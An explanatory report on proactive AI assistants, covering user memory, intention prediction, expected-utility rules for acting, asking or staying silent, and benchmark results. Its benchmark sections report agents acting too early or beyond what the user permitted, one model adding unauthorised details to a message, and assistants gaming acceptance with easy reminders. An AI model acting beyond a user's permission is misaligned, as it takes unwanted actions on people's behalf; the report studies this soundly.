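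The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes ChatGPT's memory of a user as a prose profile, much like a biography, with sections on subjects such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can read a summary of it, correct or dismiss details, and specify which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when. However, the summary may leave out details that could influence a suggestion.

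Besides memory, ChatGPT Pulse drew topics from news and trends, including subjects related to those a user had already explored. OpenAI wanted to balance personalisation with discovery, so some cards were closer to general reading suggestions than to responses to an inferred need.

Anthropic stores Claude's memory in separate entries. Until July 2026, Claude summarised a user's chats once a day. According to Anthropic, it now adds and updates individual topics during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, her next chat already uses the new date. Delays in updating memory matter more for a proactive assistant than for a chatbot, because the proactive assistant may send a reminder about the old deadline before she can correct it.

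Since 25 August, users have been able to read, edit or delete every topic in Claude's settings. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a company that has changed its name. The user corrects the name in one file, and Claude gets it right in all later conversations.

By default, Claude doesn't store information about sensitive subjects such as health, ethnicity, religion, politics or gender identity. A user can allow this, and then sees a notice whenever Claude saves such information. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status as information Claude doesn't store even if the user asks.

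The default protects privacy but makes Claude somewhat less accurate. With the setting off, Claude may plan a week of meals without remembering that the user cannot eat gluten. The setting covers only what Claude saves to memory, so if the user has connected her calendar, an assistant can still read about a weekly clinic appointment there.

When a user deletes a chat, what Claude learned from it remains until the user removes those entries separately. Under the older system, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from Claude's summary. If the consultant discussed a trip with Claude, then cancelled the trip and deleted the chat, the trip could remain in her user model.

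### Predicting intentions from phone use

A phone records much of what people do, including things they don't mention in chats with an assistant. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could infer people's intentions from their taps and swipes and then predict what they would want to do next.

A smartphone maker recorded how 90 people used their phones in March and April 2024. Whenever the phone detected a switch between apps, the participant briefly described what they were trying to do in writing. The researchers then used language models to generate more examples. The full dataset has 72,511 intentions across 52 apps. More than four-fifths are synthetic, but all the test data came from real people.

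The system first describes each action in a sentence. It then groups consecutive sentences that serve the same purpose and names that purpose. If someone opens a map, searches for a restaurant and then opens a taxi app, the system should identify two intentions, finding a restaurant and booking a ride. A model then predicts the next intention from the earlier ones, the time of day and a profile of the user's habits.

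After additional training on this data, the best models divided the actions correctly every time. They were worse at naming the intentions, with a best score of 0.50 on a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 is a perfect match. Most low scores came from descriptions that were too general or left out details, rather than from complete misunderstandings.

Predicting the next intention was harder. The researchers sorted intentions into about 120 categories, and the best model predicted the right category 54% of the time, compared with 38% before the additional training. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35% without such training, but it dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what the best current models could do.

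Writing the observations into a user model first made predictions much more accurate. When the researchers skipped the step that names past intentions and had a model predict directly from descriptions of individual actions, its accuracy on categories fell from 50% to 8.5%. A summary such as "found a restaurant, booked a ride" makes the next step easier to guess than a list of hundreds of taps full of irrelevant detail.

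The researchers also let the system carry out its predictions on simulated phones. It completed the right task in at most 22.7% of cases, compared with 47.6% when it was given the correct intention. Wrong predictions therefore accounted for much of the failure, though far from all of it.

Yan and colleagues did not ask users whether they found the suggestions useful, and their test does not cover when to make them. It also measures how well a system predicts what a person will do next, which isn't the same as what she needs. If the consultant checks her airline's app before every trip, a system can predict the next check correctly and still not help her, because she was about to open the app anyway.

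### Preparing while the user is away

An assistant can also use the time between conversations to prepare for what a user may ask next. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProAct, a system that does this. After each exchange, it predicts likely needs from the conversation and its memory. It also looks for gaps in its memory that could matter later.

If a user asks ProAct to schedule a project review for ten o'clock the next morning, it might predict that she will want slides (confidence 0.90), a summary of the project's risks (0.82) and an agenda (0.72). ProAct discards predictions with a confidence below 0.6 and scores the rest on how relevant they are to her, how much it still has to find out, how much the work would add to what it has stored, and how timely the work is. If the total is high enough, ProAct gathers the material and stores a note with its sources.

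To test the system, the researchers created ProActEval, a set of 200 fictional scenarios, each with a list of facts and a series of needs. Some needs become predictable once the user has raised an earlier one. For example, a young analyst who has just learned how much her employer adds to her retirement savings will probably ask how to enrol. A program simulates the user and skips any question the assistant has already answered. A language model judges which needs the answers covered.

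| Measure | No idle work | Idle work without prediction | ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns until all essential needs are met | 8.11 | 8.04 | 6.91 |
| Turns in which the user has to ask | 9.14 | 9.04 | 8.08 |
| Claims without support in the facts | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Predictable needs anticipated | 0% | 0% | 42.8% |
| Extra tokens per scenario | 0 | 69,800 | 111,800 |

In the middle column, researching in the background without predicting what the user would need saved almost no turns, although it used nearly 70,000 extra tokens (the fragments of words that language models process). Most of ProAct's benefit therefore came from choosing what to prepare. ProAct still used about 93,000 tokens for each turn it saved.

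Anticipating more needs did not always save the user much more time. ProAct anticipated 703 of 1,572 predictable needs, while ProactiveAgent, an earlier method that the researchers ran on GPT-4o, anticipated only 32. Yet ProAct needed 6.9 turns to meet all the essential needs, only slightly fewer than ProactiveAgent's 7.1. When the researchers let ProAct do more searches in a smaller test, it anticipated more needs, but the number of questions the user had to ask levelled off.

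ProActEval probably makes inference look easier than it is. Its scenarios have predictable needs built in, and every relevant fact is on a list. The consultant's records have no such list, and the most important fact may come from a phone call that was never recorded. The measures also don't count false alarms, so preparing unwanted material lowers a system's score only indirectly. Hu and colleagues treat the results as controlled evidence, not as a guarantee for real assistants.

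### How the inference goes wrong

The simplest failure is relying on a fact that is no longer true. In an example from OpenAI, ChatGPT recommends all-night restaurants in Singapore to a user who has flown home to California. ChatGPT's newer memory is supposed to change "you're going to Singapore in July" to "you went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This works best for facts with a date. The user model has no date for a change of job or diet until the user mentions it.

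Finished projects are harder to detect because people who ask for help with a problem rarely report that they have solved it. If the consultant settles the clash with her client by phone, her calendar still shows it. Letting old facts fade helps only partly, because users stop mentioning a project both when it is finished and when it is on hold. If the assistant forgets quickly enough to drop the settled clash, it may also forget the tax return that she put aside for three weeks and still has to file.

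When people share an account, an assistant may observe something correctly but link it to the wrong person. Suppose the consultant's colleagues also have their bookings sent to her mailbox. The assistant will then see many more flights that clash with her calls when she doesn't want to move the call. If the chance of seeing a clash in that case rises from 0.05 to 0.2, the posterior in the earlier calculation falls from 0.64 to 0.31. An assistant that assumes every booking is hers will keep using 0.05 and be too confident each time. Claude's separate memory for each project would not solve this, because it divides information by subject rather than by person.

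An assistant can easily mistake a habit for a wish because a record of behaviour doesn't include what the person thinks of it. Someone who orders takeaway every evening may want the assistant to order it for her, or may be trying to stop. A system trained to predict her next action would suggest takeaway in either case. General User Models can make a similar unsupported inference. From one author's exercise logs and step counts, the system inferred that the author was "prioritizing their paper deadline over routine physical exercise". The logs can show that someone exercised less, but not that the person preferred to.

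An assistant's own suggestions can make this worse. If it suggests takeaway and she accepts because she is tired, it can count the order as more evidence that she wants takeaway. The experts in Microsoft's study made the same mistake when volunteers followed their bad advice and they took this as proof that they had guessed right.

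## How does it decide whether to act, ask or stay silent?

After inferring that the consultant probably wants her call moved, an assistant still has to decide what to do. A 64% chance that she does might justify a line in her morning briefing but not a message to her client. The standard way to choose is to compare the *expected utility* of each option. The assistant assigns a value to each of an option's possible outcomes, multiplies each value by the outcome's probability, and adds the results. It then takes the option with the highest total.

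### LookOut

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied this method to software assistants. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can take the next step. Researchers then disagreed about whether to build agents that act for people or better tools for people to use themselves, and Horvitz wanted to combine the two. Several of his twelve principles cover when to act, ask or stay silent. A system should ask when it is unsure, but consider that a needless question would bother the user. It should also make its wrong guesses easy to reject and, when uncertain, do less but do it correctly.

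His example was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule an appointment. The researchers had trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

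LookOut's mistakes were easy to correct or ignore. It only drafted appointments, which the user could edit before saving. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the likely week instead of picking a day. If the user ignored its question, it waited for a time based on how likely they were estimated to want help, then displayed an apology and disappeared. Users could also choose a mode in which LookOut only put a red check mark on its icon when it would otherwise have stepped in, so they could judge its guesses without being interrupted.

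### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the need is real. Let *G* be the gain from acting on a real need, compared with staying silent, and *L* the loss from acting when there is no need, again compared with silence. Acting brings the gain with probability *p* and the loss with probability 1 − *p*, so it beats silence when:

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

Collecting the terms with *p* on one side gives *p* × (*G* + *L*) > *L*, and therefore:

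*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

The assistant should act when the probability that an action is needed exceeds L / (L + G), where L is the loss from a needless action and G is the gain from a needed one. The threshold is 0.5 if the loss and gain are equal, and 0.9 if the loss is nine times the gain. Conversely, a user who tells her assistant to act only when it is 90% sure is treating a needless action as nine times as bad as a needed one is good. LookOut let users set either the values or the thresholds.

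Suppose that moving the call is worth 10 to the consultant if she wants it moved and −15 if she doesn't, while silence is worth 0. The threshold for acting is then a probability of 15 / (15 + 10), or 0.6, that she wants it moved. At a probability of 0.64, acting is slightly better than silence, with an expected value of 0.64 × 10 − 0.36 × 15 = 1. These values are invented, and only their ratio affects the threshold.

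### Asking first

The assistant can also ask her. Suppose she always answers correctly, and that reading and answering the question has a value of −2 for her. Asking is then worth 8 if she wants the call moved, because the assistant then moves it, and −2 if she doesn't.

Compared with staying silent, asking gains 8 when the need is real and loses 2 when it isn't, so asking is better when the probability that the need is real is above 2 / (2 + 8), or 0.2. Compared with asking, acting without asking gains an extra 2 when the need is real and loses an extra 13 when it isn't, so acting is better only when that probability is above 13 / (13 + 2), or about 0.87.

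| Chance that she wants the call moved | Silence | Ask | Move the call | Move the call, if a wrong move costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **0** | −1.0 | −12.5 | −89.0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | **0.5** | −8.8 | −72.5 |
| 0.64 | 0 | **4.4** | 1.0 | −29.6 |
| 0.84 | 0 | **6.4** | 6.0 | −7.6 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 7.5 | **8.8** | 4.5 |

Bold marks the best option in each row, excluding the last column. The assistant should ask at both 0.64 and 0.84, the two probabilities calculated earlier from the consultant's records. The threshold of 0.6 no longer matters, because asking is better than both acting and staying silent at that probability.

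If a wrong move does 100 units of harm, perhaps because it could lose her the client, acting instead of asking risks 98 more units of harm for 2 more units of benefit. The upper threshold rises to 98 / (98 + 2), or 0.98, so the assistant should ask even at a probability of 0.95. A small chance of serious harm can therefore justify asking for approval even when the assistant is nearly always right.

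Tang and colleagues argue that some limits should be kept out of the sum, because a large enough benefit could otherwise outweigh them. In their model, the assistant first rules out any action that it has no permission for or whose chance of severe harm exceeds a fixed limit, then compares the remaining options. For example, if the consultant tolerates at most a 5% chance that her assistant moves a call wrongly, and the probability that the move is right is 0.84, the assistant may not move the call, however much time that would save, but it may still ask her.

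They also point out that the probability of a need is not enough to choose an action. Two assistants might both be 90% sure that she wants the call moved, but if one writes clumsy messages, its action is worth less, so it should need a higher probability before acting.

### Interruptions and waiting

The value of each option changes with the user's situation. Horvitz gives the example of a user who is concentrating on something else. An unwanted action is worse for her, so the threshold for acting should rise. A larger screen lowers the threshold because a needless window covers less of her work. Being in a hurry also lowers it, because staying silent when she needs help then does more harm.

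Suppose the consultant is presenting to a client's board, and the penalty for asking her a question rises from 2 to 7. Asking is then worth 3 if the need is real and −7 if it isn't. If the probability that the need is real is 0.64, the expected value of asking falls to −0.6, while moving the call without asking is still worth 1. Messaging her client without telling her is now the best of the three options.

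That conclusion is odd, because being busy does not make her more willing to have an assistant write to her clients. The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the option of asking an hour later, when the presentation is over. The penalty for a question would then be back to 2, and asking would be worth 4.4, minus any loss from the delay. In Tang and colleagues' model, the value of silence includes this chance to watch for longer and step in later.

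Waiting can also bring better information. Suppose the only doubt is whose seat the booking is for, and the airline will email the passenger's name this evening. If the assistant waits for the email, it will move the call only if the move is right. Waiting is therefore worth 0.64 × 10, or 6.4, compared with 4.4 for asking now and 1 for acting now. But if the client's free slots on Friday are filling up, so that a needed move is worth only 6 by evening, waiting is worth 3.8 and the assistant should ask now.

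An assistant gains nothing by waiting for evidence that cannot change its decision. If it sees the consultant look through Friday's free slots, the probability rises from 0.64 to 0.84, as before. If she doesn't look, and that halves the odds, the probability falls to 0.47. Asking is the best option in either case, so the assistant has no reason to wait and see whether she looks.

LookOut used a simpler method to time its offers of help. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before they opened the calendar themselves. This time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long email. It could also learn an individual user's reading habits.

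Recent assistants have often acted at worse moments. In a trial described in *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten players complained about interruptions from PEARL, an assistant that gives advice during a game, and one said it commented on every change before he had finished making it. They rarely objected to the advice, and several liked the explanations they had asked for. Users of Gumbo, the assistant that learns from screenshots, told Shaikh and colleagues that it suggested things they were already finishing or had done.

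### What to ask, and whom

The calculation assumed that the assistant would ask a good question. *ProAgent* (2025) tested proactive assistants with 20 people in daily life. The participants often saw generic offers of help as needless interruptions and preferred concrete information, such as arrival times and price comparisons. If the assistant asks "Do you need help with Thursday?", the consultant still has to find the clash herself. It could instead ask, "Your 3:00 call overlaps with your 2:30 flight. Shall I suggest Friday at 10:00?" This takes about as long to read, and she can answer with one word.

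*Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an agent estimate how much an answer would improve its final action, and ask only if that improvement outweighs the downside of asking. In the flight example, knowing the truth would raise the expected value from 1 to 6.4, so an answer is worth up to 5.4. If the clash involved only a reminder that the consultant had set for herself, the assistant might be just as uncertain, but an answer would be worth almost nothing.

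Sometimes the assistant should look something up instead of asking. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) describes PROUR, a method that sorts an agent's uncertainty by its source. If the user's goal is unclear, the agent asks. If the goal is clear but the agent lacks facts about the outside world, it looks them up. If neither is in doubt, it acts. The consultant's assistant could open the booking to find out whose seat it is, but it would have to ask her whether she would rather move the call or the flight.

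*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) gives a rule that avoids unreliable probabilities. An agent should act if one action is acceptable under every plausible reading of what the user wants. For example, if the consultant might want a call on Friday at 9:00 or at 10:00, a provisional hold on the whole morning suits both readings. The agent should ask if each reading is feasible but they call for different actions. If no action can satisfy the request, it should propose the smallest change to the request that the user's limits allow. However, the rule treats a far-fetched reading the same as a likely one as long as both count as plausible.

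Li and colleagues found that language models could recognise when they needed to ask or propose a change, but often asked or proposed changes even when they already had good grounds to act. An assistant that can detect uncertainty may therefore still misjudge whether it matters.

### Prompted judgments

The simplest way to have a language-model agent decide is to describe the situation in a prompt and let the model choose, as OpenClaw's timed checks do. This method needs no training, but it also doesn't require anyone to specify how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed need. The model still makes a trade-off between the two, and the user cannot see it or adjust it the way LookOut's users could.

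*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten current models look through simulated emails, calendars and files, then either step in or do nothing. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 of the results. Of the responses they rejected, 61.2% came too early or went further than the evidence or the user's permission supported. Premature interventions were almost three times as common as late ones.

The two models whose responses were most often acceptable, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5, stayed silent in about 30% of cases. Seven of the other eight did so in at most 5%. The remaining model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, stayed silent in 21% of cases, but the annotators judged nearly half of those silences to be mistakes.

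A designer can also prompt the language model to estimate the values in the expected-utility formula. Gumbo prompts the model to estimate its confidence in a suggestion, the benefit if the user values it, the harm of a false alarm and the harm of a missed chance to help. An ordinary program then compares the expected value of interrupting with that of staying silent. Because the estimates are explicit, a designer can inspect them and correct mistakes. But they are still guesses, and a harm score of 7 may not match the user's actual annoyance.

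Shaikh and colleagues found that the formula still let through too many suggestions. It evaluates each suggestion separately, although the tenth message in an hour bothers a user more than the first. They added a limit of one suggestion per minute, which prevents the worst bursts but still allows 60 suggestions an hour, regardless of what the user is doing.

The formula also depends on accurate probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure of their accuracy, is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The confidence scores for the statements about users that Gumbo relies on had a Brier score of 0.17 in the earlier test on emails. When five people used Gumbo on their own computers, the Brier score was 0.28, slightly worse than saying 50%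 every time.

Most of that error came from underconfidence. Shaikh and colleagues prefer this to overconfidence, and it is the safer mistake when the alternative is acting wrongly. But an underconfident assistant will ask when it could act and stay silent when it should ask.

### Trained filters

Another approach is to train a model on examples of when help is welcome and use it as a filter. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, trained a small language model to estimate two probabilities, that the user needs help and that she would accept an offer. The system speaks only if the second probability reaches this threshold:

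*cost of a false alarm* / (*cost of a false alarm* + *probability of need* × *cost of a missed need*)

When a need is less likely, the system must be surer that the user will accept help before it offers any. If an unwanted offer and a missed need are treated as equally bad, and the chance of need is 64%, the system speaks when acceptance is at least 61% likely. If the chance of need falls to 25%, acceptance must be at least 80% likely. The system evaluates a case again, more slowly, when it is so close to the threshold that a small error could change the decision. This happened in about 11% of cases.

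Fu and colleagues tested the filter on 233 recorded sequences of people's activity in coding, writing and daily life. About 23% of its interventions were false alarms, compared with 50% for an earlier model that other researchers had trained for the same task. Three language models made most of the judgments of whether help was needed by voting on each case. In a check on 229 events, the vote matched human volunteers' judgments 89% of the time.

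They also tried ignoring the probability of need and using acceptance alone. The share of false alarms rose to 62.5%, which they attribute to users often accepting suggestions that are helpful but badly timed. A filter that learns only from acceptance can therefore interrupt people too often.

Another of their experiments shows why the probabilities need to be well calibrated. They applied three rules to the same small model before its special training, when its probabilities were unreliable:

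| Rule | Needs caught | Interventions that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed threshold of 0.5 | 92% | 28% |
| A threshold calculated from the two costs | 39% | 40% |
| A threshold calculated from the costs and the probability of need | 72% | 32% |

The crude fixed threshold did best on both measures. The calculated thresholds are better in theory, but they rely more heavily on numbers that were wrong. In the flight example, an assistant that reports a probability of 0.9 for cases in which the consultant wants the call moved only 64% of the time will move the call without asking. It will gain 1 on average, when asking would have gained 4.4.

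A simple correction is to compare the model's probabilities with known outcomes and adjust them all by one factor. Applied after training, this reduced false alarms in Fu and colleagues' system from 25% to 23%. Because the correction is based on past cases, it may stop working if the user or their work changes.

The filter assigns one explicit penalty to missed needs and another to false alarms, and both stay fixed throughout an interaction. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a missed need matters more as a deadline approaches, and that a false alarm matters less when the user is visibly stuck. They also warn that such a filter could suppress a security warning because it predicts that the user will dismiss it, and they recommend that designers exempt such warnings.

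*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes SURE-Act, which learns the value of each option directly. At each decision, the researchers tried every permitted option (acting, gathering evidence, asking the user or handing over to a person) in its own copy of a simulated environment, then let the agent continue and recorded the outcome. They trained a controller to predict these outcomes and pick the best option. It improved average results for three sizes of model, though the gain was less certain after the researchers accounted for similarities among many of the tasks. Because chance affects each trial, one run per option can rank the options wrongly.

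### Learning from dismissals

An assistant can also adjust to its user based on which offers the user accepts or dismisses. Gumbo records each thumbs-down in its user model as a sentence saying that the user disliked that suggestion. The language model then takes this sentence into account in later estimates. This tailors the assistant to one person, unlike a filter trained on other people's behaviour.

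But a dismissal doesn't show why the user refused. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), a person secretly played the part of the assistant and chose when to speak. One participant muttered "whatever that means" while reading, then politely declined when the assistant offered to explain. He might have understood the phrase already, not cared what it meant, or wanted to keep reading. An assistant that treats every refusal as proof that there was no need will sometimes lower its estimate of *p* when it should only have waited.

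A more serious problem is that dismissals provide evidence only about the times when the assistant spoke, which Tang and colleagues call *selective feedback*. Dismissals can therefore correct an assistant that offers help too often, but not one that offers it too rarely. Suppose an assistant estimates a 50% chance that the consultant wants help whenever a call clashes with her son's school pick-up, but the real figure is 10%. It asks, she turns down nine offers out of ten, and it corrects the estimate. Now suppose it starts with an estimate of 10% and the real figure is 50%. Its estimate is below the 20% threshold for asking, so it never asks and never gets the evidence it needs to correct the estimate.

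An assistant that tries to maximise acceptance has another incentive to play safe, because it can score well by offering reminders that the consultant would accept but did not need, while avoiding harder cases where she might benefit more.

One remedy is for the assistant to speak occasionally when it would normally stay silent. If it does so in a random tenth of the cases just below its threshold for speaking, it can count each response as ten when it updates its estimates. The assistant must record the probability of each choice it made, and the method works only for options that had some chance of being chosen. It also deliberately interrupts people when the assistant expects to be wrong, so Tang and colleagues would restrict it to settings where this is safe and ethical.

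If the user opened her calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut saved the message as an example of one that called for scheduling. It did this whether or not it had offered help, so it could also learn from messages on which it had stayed silent.

This works only when the user notices the need and deals with it herself. The consultant who has overlooked the clash with her flight won't open her calendar, so the assistant sees the same inaction it would see if there were no problem. If it wrongly stays silent, it may have no evidence of its mistake until the client emails on Thursday afternoon to ask why she isn't on the call.

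## How often do proactive agents get it right in tests?

In HALO-Arena, an October 2026 test by Pei and colleagues, people judged what ten current models did in simulated everyday situations. They accepted 73% of the best model's choices and 30% of the worst model's. The test also showed that most models rarely stay silent. The best scores on other tests range from 37% to 75%, but each test measures something different, so the scores cannot be averaged or read as a trend.

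To test an assistant on the consultant's Thursday, a tester must first establish that she needed help, since the seat might be a colleague's. The assistant must then find the clash, speak up while there is still time to move the call, and do as much as she would want and no more. The tester also needs cases in which the seat isn't hers, to check that the assistant stays silent. Most tests cover only some of these requirements.

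### Precision, recall and F1

*Precision* is the share of an assistant's interventions that met a real need. *Recall* is the share of real needs that it met. *F1* combines them into one number, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a tester picks 100 moments from the consultant's month, and she needs help at 50 of them. A cautious assistant steps in 40 times and is right 30 times. Its precision is 0.75 (30/40), its recall is 0.6 (30/50), and its F1 is 0.67.

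Another assistant steps in at all 100 moments. Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is also 0.67. But it bothers her needlessly 50 times, compared with 10 for the cautious assistant. F1 doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't count the times an assistant is right to stay silent.

In *Proactive Agent*, one of the early tests of language models on this task, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) recorded people's keyboard, mouse and browser activity and used it to create 233 test events in coding, writing and daily life. At each event, the agent either proposes a task or stays silent, and silence counts as correct if the person needs nothing. The best model, a small one called Qwen2-7B with extra training on 6,790 simulated events, had an F1 score of 66.47%.

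An assistant that always stepped in would get almost exactly the same F1 score as Lu and colleagues' model if half the events called for help. Fu and colleagues, who appear to have tested their filter on the same 233 events, reported that half the interventions of an earlier trained model were false alarms. If that model was Lu and colleagues', its F1 score implies a recall of about 99%, so it reached that score by offering help very often.

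To choose a judge for the proposals, Lu and colleagues asked people to label a sample, then tested how well language models matched their judgments on 120 cases, half of which people had found acceptable. GPT-4o approved all but one, including every false alarm and nearly every case where the agent stayed silent when someone needed help. It agreed with people only 51% of the time, though its F1 was 67%. A small model trained on the human labels reached an F1 of 92%, so Lu and colleagues used it as the judge.

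### Making the agent search

Lu and colleagues' agents receive a record of what the user is doing. A real assistant often has to find the relevant facts among many irrelevant ones, which is much harder.

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduces PROBE, a test with 1,000 cases about fictional office workers based on LinkedIn profiles. Each case contains about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents, a few of which reveal a problem such as an overdue review. The agent must pick out those few, describe the problem, choose the one correct action from about 25, and specify details such as the recipient.

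GPT-5 found the relevant documents with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.59. It tied with Claude Opus 4.1 for the highest score on choosing the action, at 0.40. An agent earns half a point for the right action with most of the important details, so 0.40 doesn't mean the models fully solved 40% of the cases.

Even that score depended on giving the models all the documents at once, about 108,000 tokens of text. Pasternak and colleagues also tested three agent programs that had to find documents with search tools. The best scored only 0.11, although all three ran on GPT-5-mini, which had done nearly as well as GPT-5 when it could read everything. A few years of the consultant's email would not fit into a single prompt, so an assistant would have to search it.

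People also found the task hard. Even with the irrelevant documents removed and the relevant ones summarised, three annotators averaged 0.71 for describing the problem and 0.67 for choosing the action.

PROBE's results are more than a year old, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 have since had several successors. Later papers describe PROBE but test newer models only on their own tests, so PROBE's 40% figure is a poor guide to how current models would score on it.

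HALO-Arena also makes agents search for information, and its results suggest that current models often don't search enough. Its simulated apps show events as they happen, but at least one fact relevant to the decision is in a separate database or text file. People accepted 59% of the reminders that models sent after reading some of that material, compared with 41% when the models had read none. The difference shrank to about 9 percentage points when Pei and colleagues compared reminders at the same moments and allowed for differences between models. That gain is still meaningful, but the models chose when to search, so other differences between the cases may explain part of it.

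### Needs that come up along the way

Some unstated needs arise while the assistant is already working on a request. *π-Bench* (2026) has 100 tasks for five simulated professionals, including a pharmacist, a marketer and a law trainee. Each task starts with a vague request, and the user has wishes she doesn't mention, such as a file-naming format she chose in an earlier session. The tasks include 524 of these unstated wishes.

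An agent gets credit for a simulated user's wish if it fulfils the wish unprompted or asks a well-aimed question about it, but not if the user has to bring it up. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 67%. Claude Opus 4.6 led on a separate measure of whether the finished work is correct, with 68%.

Some models did well on finished work or proactivity, but not both. Kimi K2.5 scored 62% for finished work but only 43% for proactivity, because it often waited for the user to explain what she wanted. The gap was widest in legal handoffs, where models averaged 84% for finished work and 38% for proactivity. They could usually draft the document but didn't point out missing materials or follow-up steps.

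Agents also scored higher on the test when they had a history with the user. When the researchers removed earlier sessions that a task depended on, proactivity scores fell by an average of 9.5 points, while scores for finished work fell by only 2.5. Without the history, the user had to explain more, but the agent could still do the job after the explanation.

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 198 conversations with 624 scored replies. In some cases, the model has to infer something from a single detail the user mentioned, and in others it has to combine several details. The hardest cases come after the user has said the task is finished. For example, a user who has prepared the paperwork for an event mentions that she will load her car after work the next day. A good reply suggests that she load last whatever she will need first, so that it is easy to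 reach.

The best models passed 73% of the cases with a single detail and 75% of those with several, but only 37% of those at the end of a task. Fourteen of the 16 models passed fewer than 20% of the end-of-task cases. Harfi and colleagues classified 1,079 of the failures. In 45%, the model repeated work it had already delivered, and in 44%, it closed with a pleasantry or a general offer of help.

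Neither test does much to measure restraint. π-Bench's proactivity score is a form of recall, since it counts the wishes an agent found and subtracts nothing for pointless questions. ProactBench scores only the replies where the researchers had planted a need. A model that added advice to every message would lose no points for the unwanted advice.

### Timing and extent

Two other tests from 2026 deal more directly with when to step in. ProAgentBench uses records of real computer activity. According to Oh and colleagues, it scores the timing of an intervention separately from its content, but it only tests whether the agent can predict what the user would ask for, not whether the agent can do it. PARE simulates both the apps and a user who moves between them. The agent has to infer the user's goal from their actions, get their consent and complete the task.

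Oh and colleagues' own test, Proactivity-Gym, covers longer periods. Each of its ten scenarios lasts seven to ten simulated days, and what the agent does on one day changes what happens later. In one scenario, a user asks whether a monitor really costs £150. The agent should work out that she also needs a £10 cable to connect it to her laptop. If it orders the monitor, it may later have to deal with a delivery with the wrong cable.

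Each scenario has three versions of the user. One wants to approve changes, another lets the agent carry out specified actions alone, and a third falls in between. Placing the order without asking can therefore be right for one user and wrong for another.

Oh and colleagues tested nine models in 23 combinations with three agent programs. Claude Opus 5 did best, but its results depended on the program:

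| Measure | In Claude Code | In OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work, out of 100 | 62.7 | 67.4 |
| Does the urgent task now and postpones the other | 41% | 62% |
| Goes as far as the user wants | 54% | 50% |

All the other models averaged below 20% on the second measure, which covers moments when two tasks compete for limited time. Across all combinations, agents prioritized the urgent task 44% of the time but explicitly postponed the other only 11% of the time. An agent that quietly left the other task for later got no credit, so the low scores don't mean agents usually chose the wrong task.

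In the main runs, the models worked without step-by-step reasoning. When Oh and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest reasoning setting in Codex, another agent program, the quality of its work rose from 50 to 59. It barely got better at choosing how far to go, so more reasoning doesn't seem to fix that problem.

HALO-Arena uses shorter episodes but distinguishes more kinds of mistake. Its 400 scenarios cover 50 fictional people, and in each scenario a need develops over four to six events. The model sees the events up to one point, which may be too early or too late to help, and then takes a single action or none. If a judge rejects an intervention, the judge classifies the problem as its timing, how far it went, or something else, such as a claim without evidence.

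Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest acceptance rate at 73%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 70% and Grok 4.7 at 65%. DeepSeek V4-Pro led the open models with 57%. Most rejected responses came too early or went too far. Among the well-timed responses that people rejected, 53% of reminders offered too little help, while 76% of actions that changed something in the world went too far.

In one case, according to the user's records, the message could contain only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent just those words, and the judge accepted the message. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, so the judge rejected its message as excessive. Both models found the need and chose to send a message, so a test that checked only those two steps would have scored them the same.

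When simulated users in Proactivity-Gym had delegated an action, agents ended without a valid attempt to carry it out 77% of the time. Even Claude Opus 5 did so 46% of the time. These mistakes are the opposite of those in HALO-Arena, where agents acted without permission, but both fit agents that pay too little attention to what a particular user has allowed. Training agents simply to do less would fix the mistakes in HALO-Arena but cause more of those in Proactivity-Gym.

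### Who judges, and what counts against an agent

| Test | Where the agent gets its evidence | Who judges | Does a needless intervention lower the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProactiveBench, by Lu and colleagues | A record of the user's activity | A model trained on human verdicts | Yes, by lowering precision |
| PROBE, by Pasternak and colleagues | Emails and documents | An answer key and a language model | Not tested, because every case contains a problem |
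| *π-Bench* | Files, past sessions and answers from a simulated user | GPT-5.4 and fixed rules | Not in the proactivity score |
| ProactBench, by Harfi and colleagues | The conversation so far | GPT-5.4 | Not tested, because every scored reply has a planted need |
| Proactivity-Gym, by Oh and colleagues | Simulated apps and messages | Fixed rules and two language models | In some cases, where the right choice is to do nothing |
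| HALO-Arena, by Pei and colleagues | Simulated apps, databases and files | People | Yes, because judges reject it |

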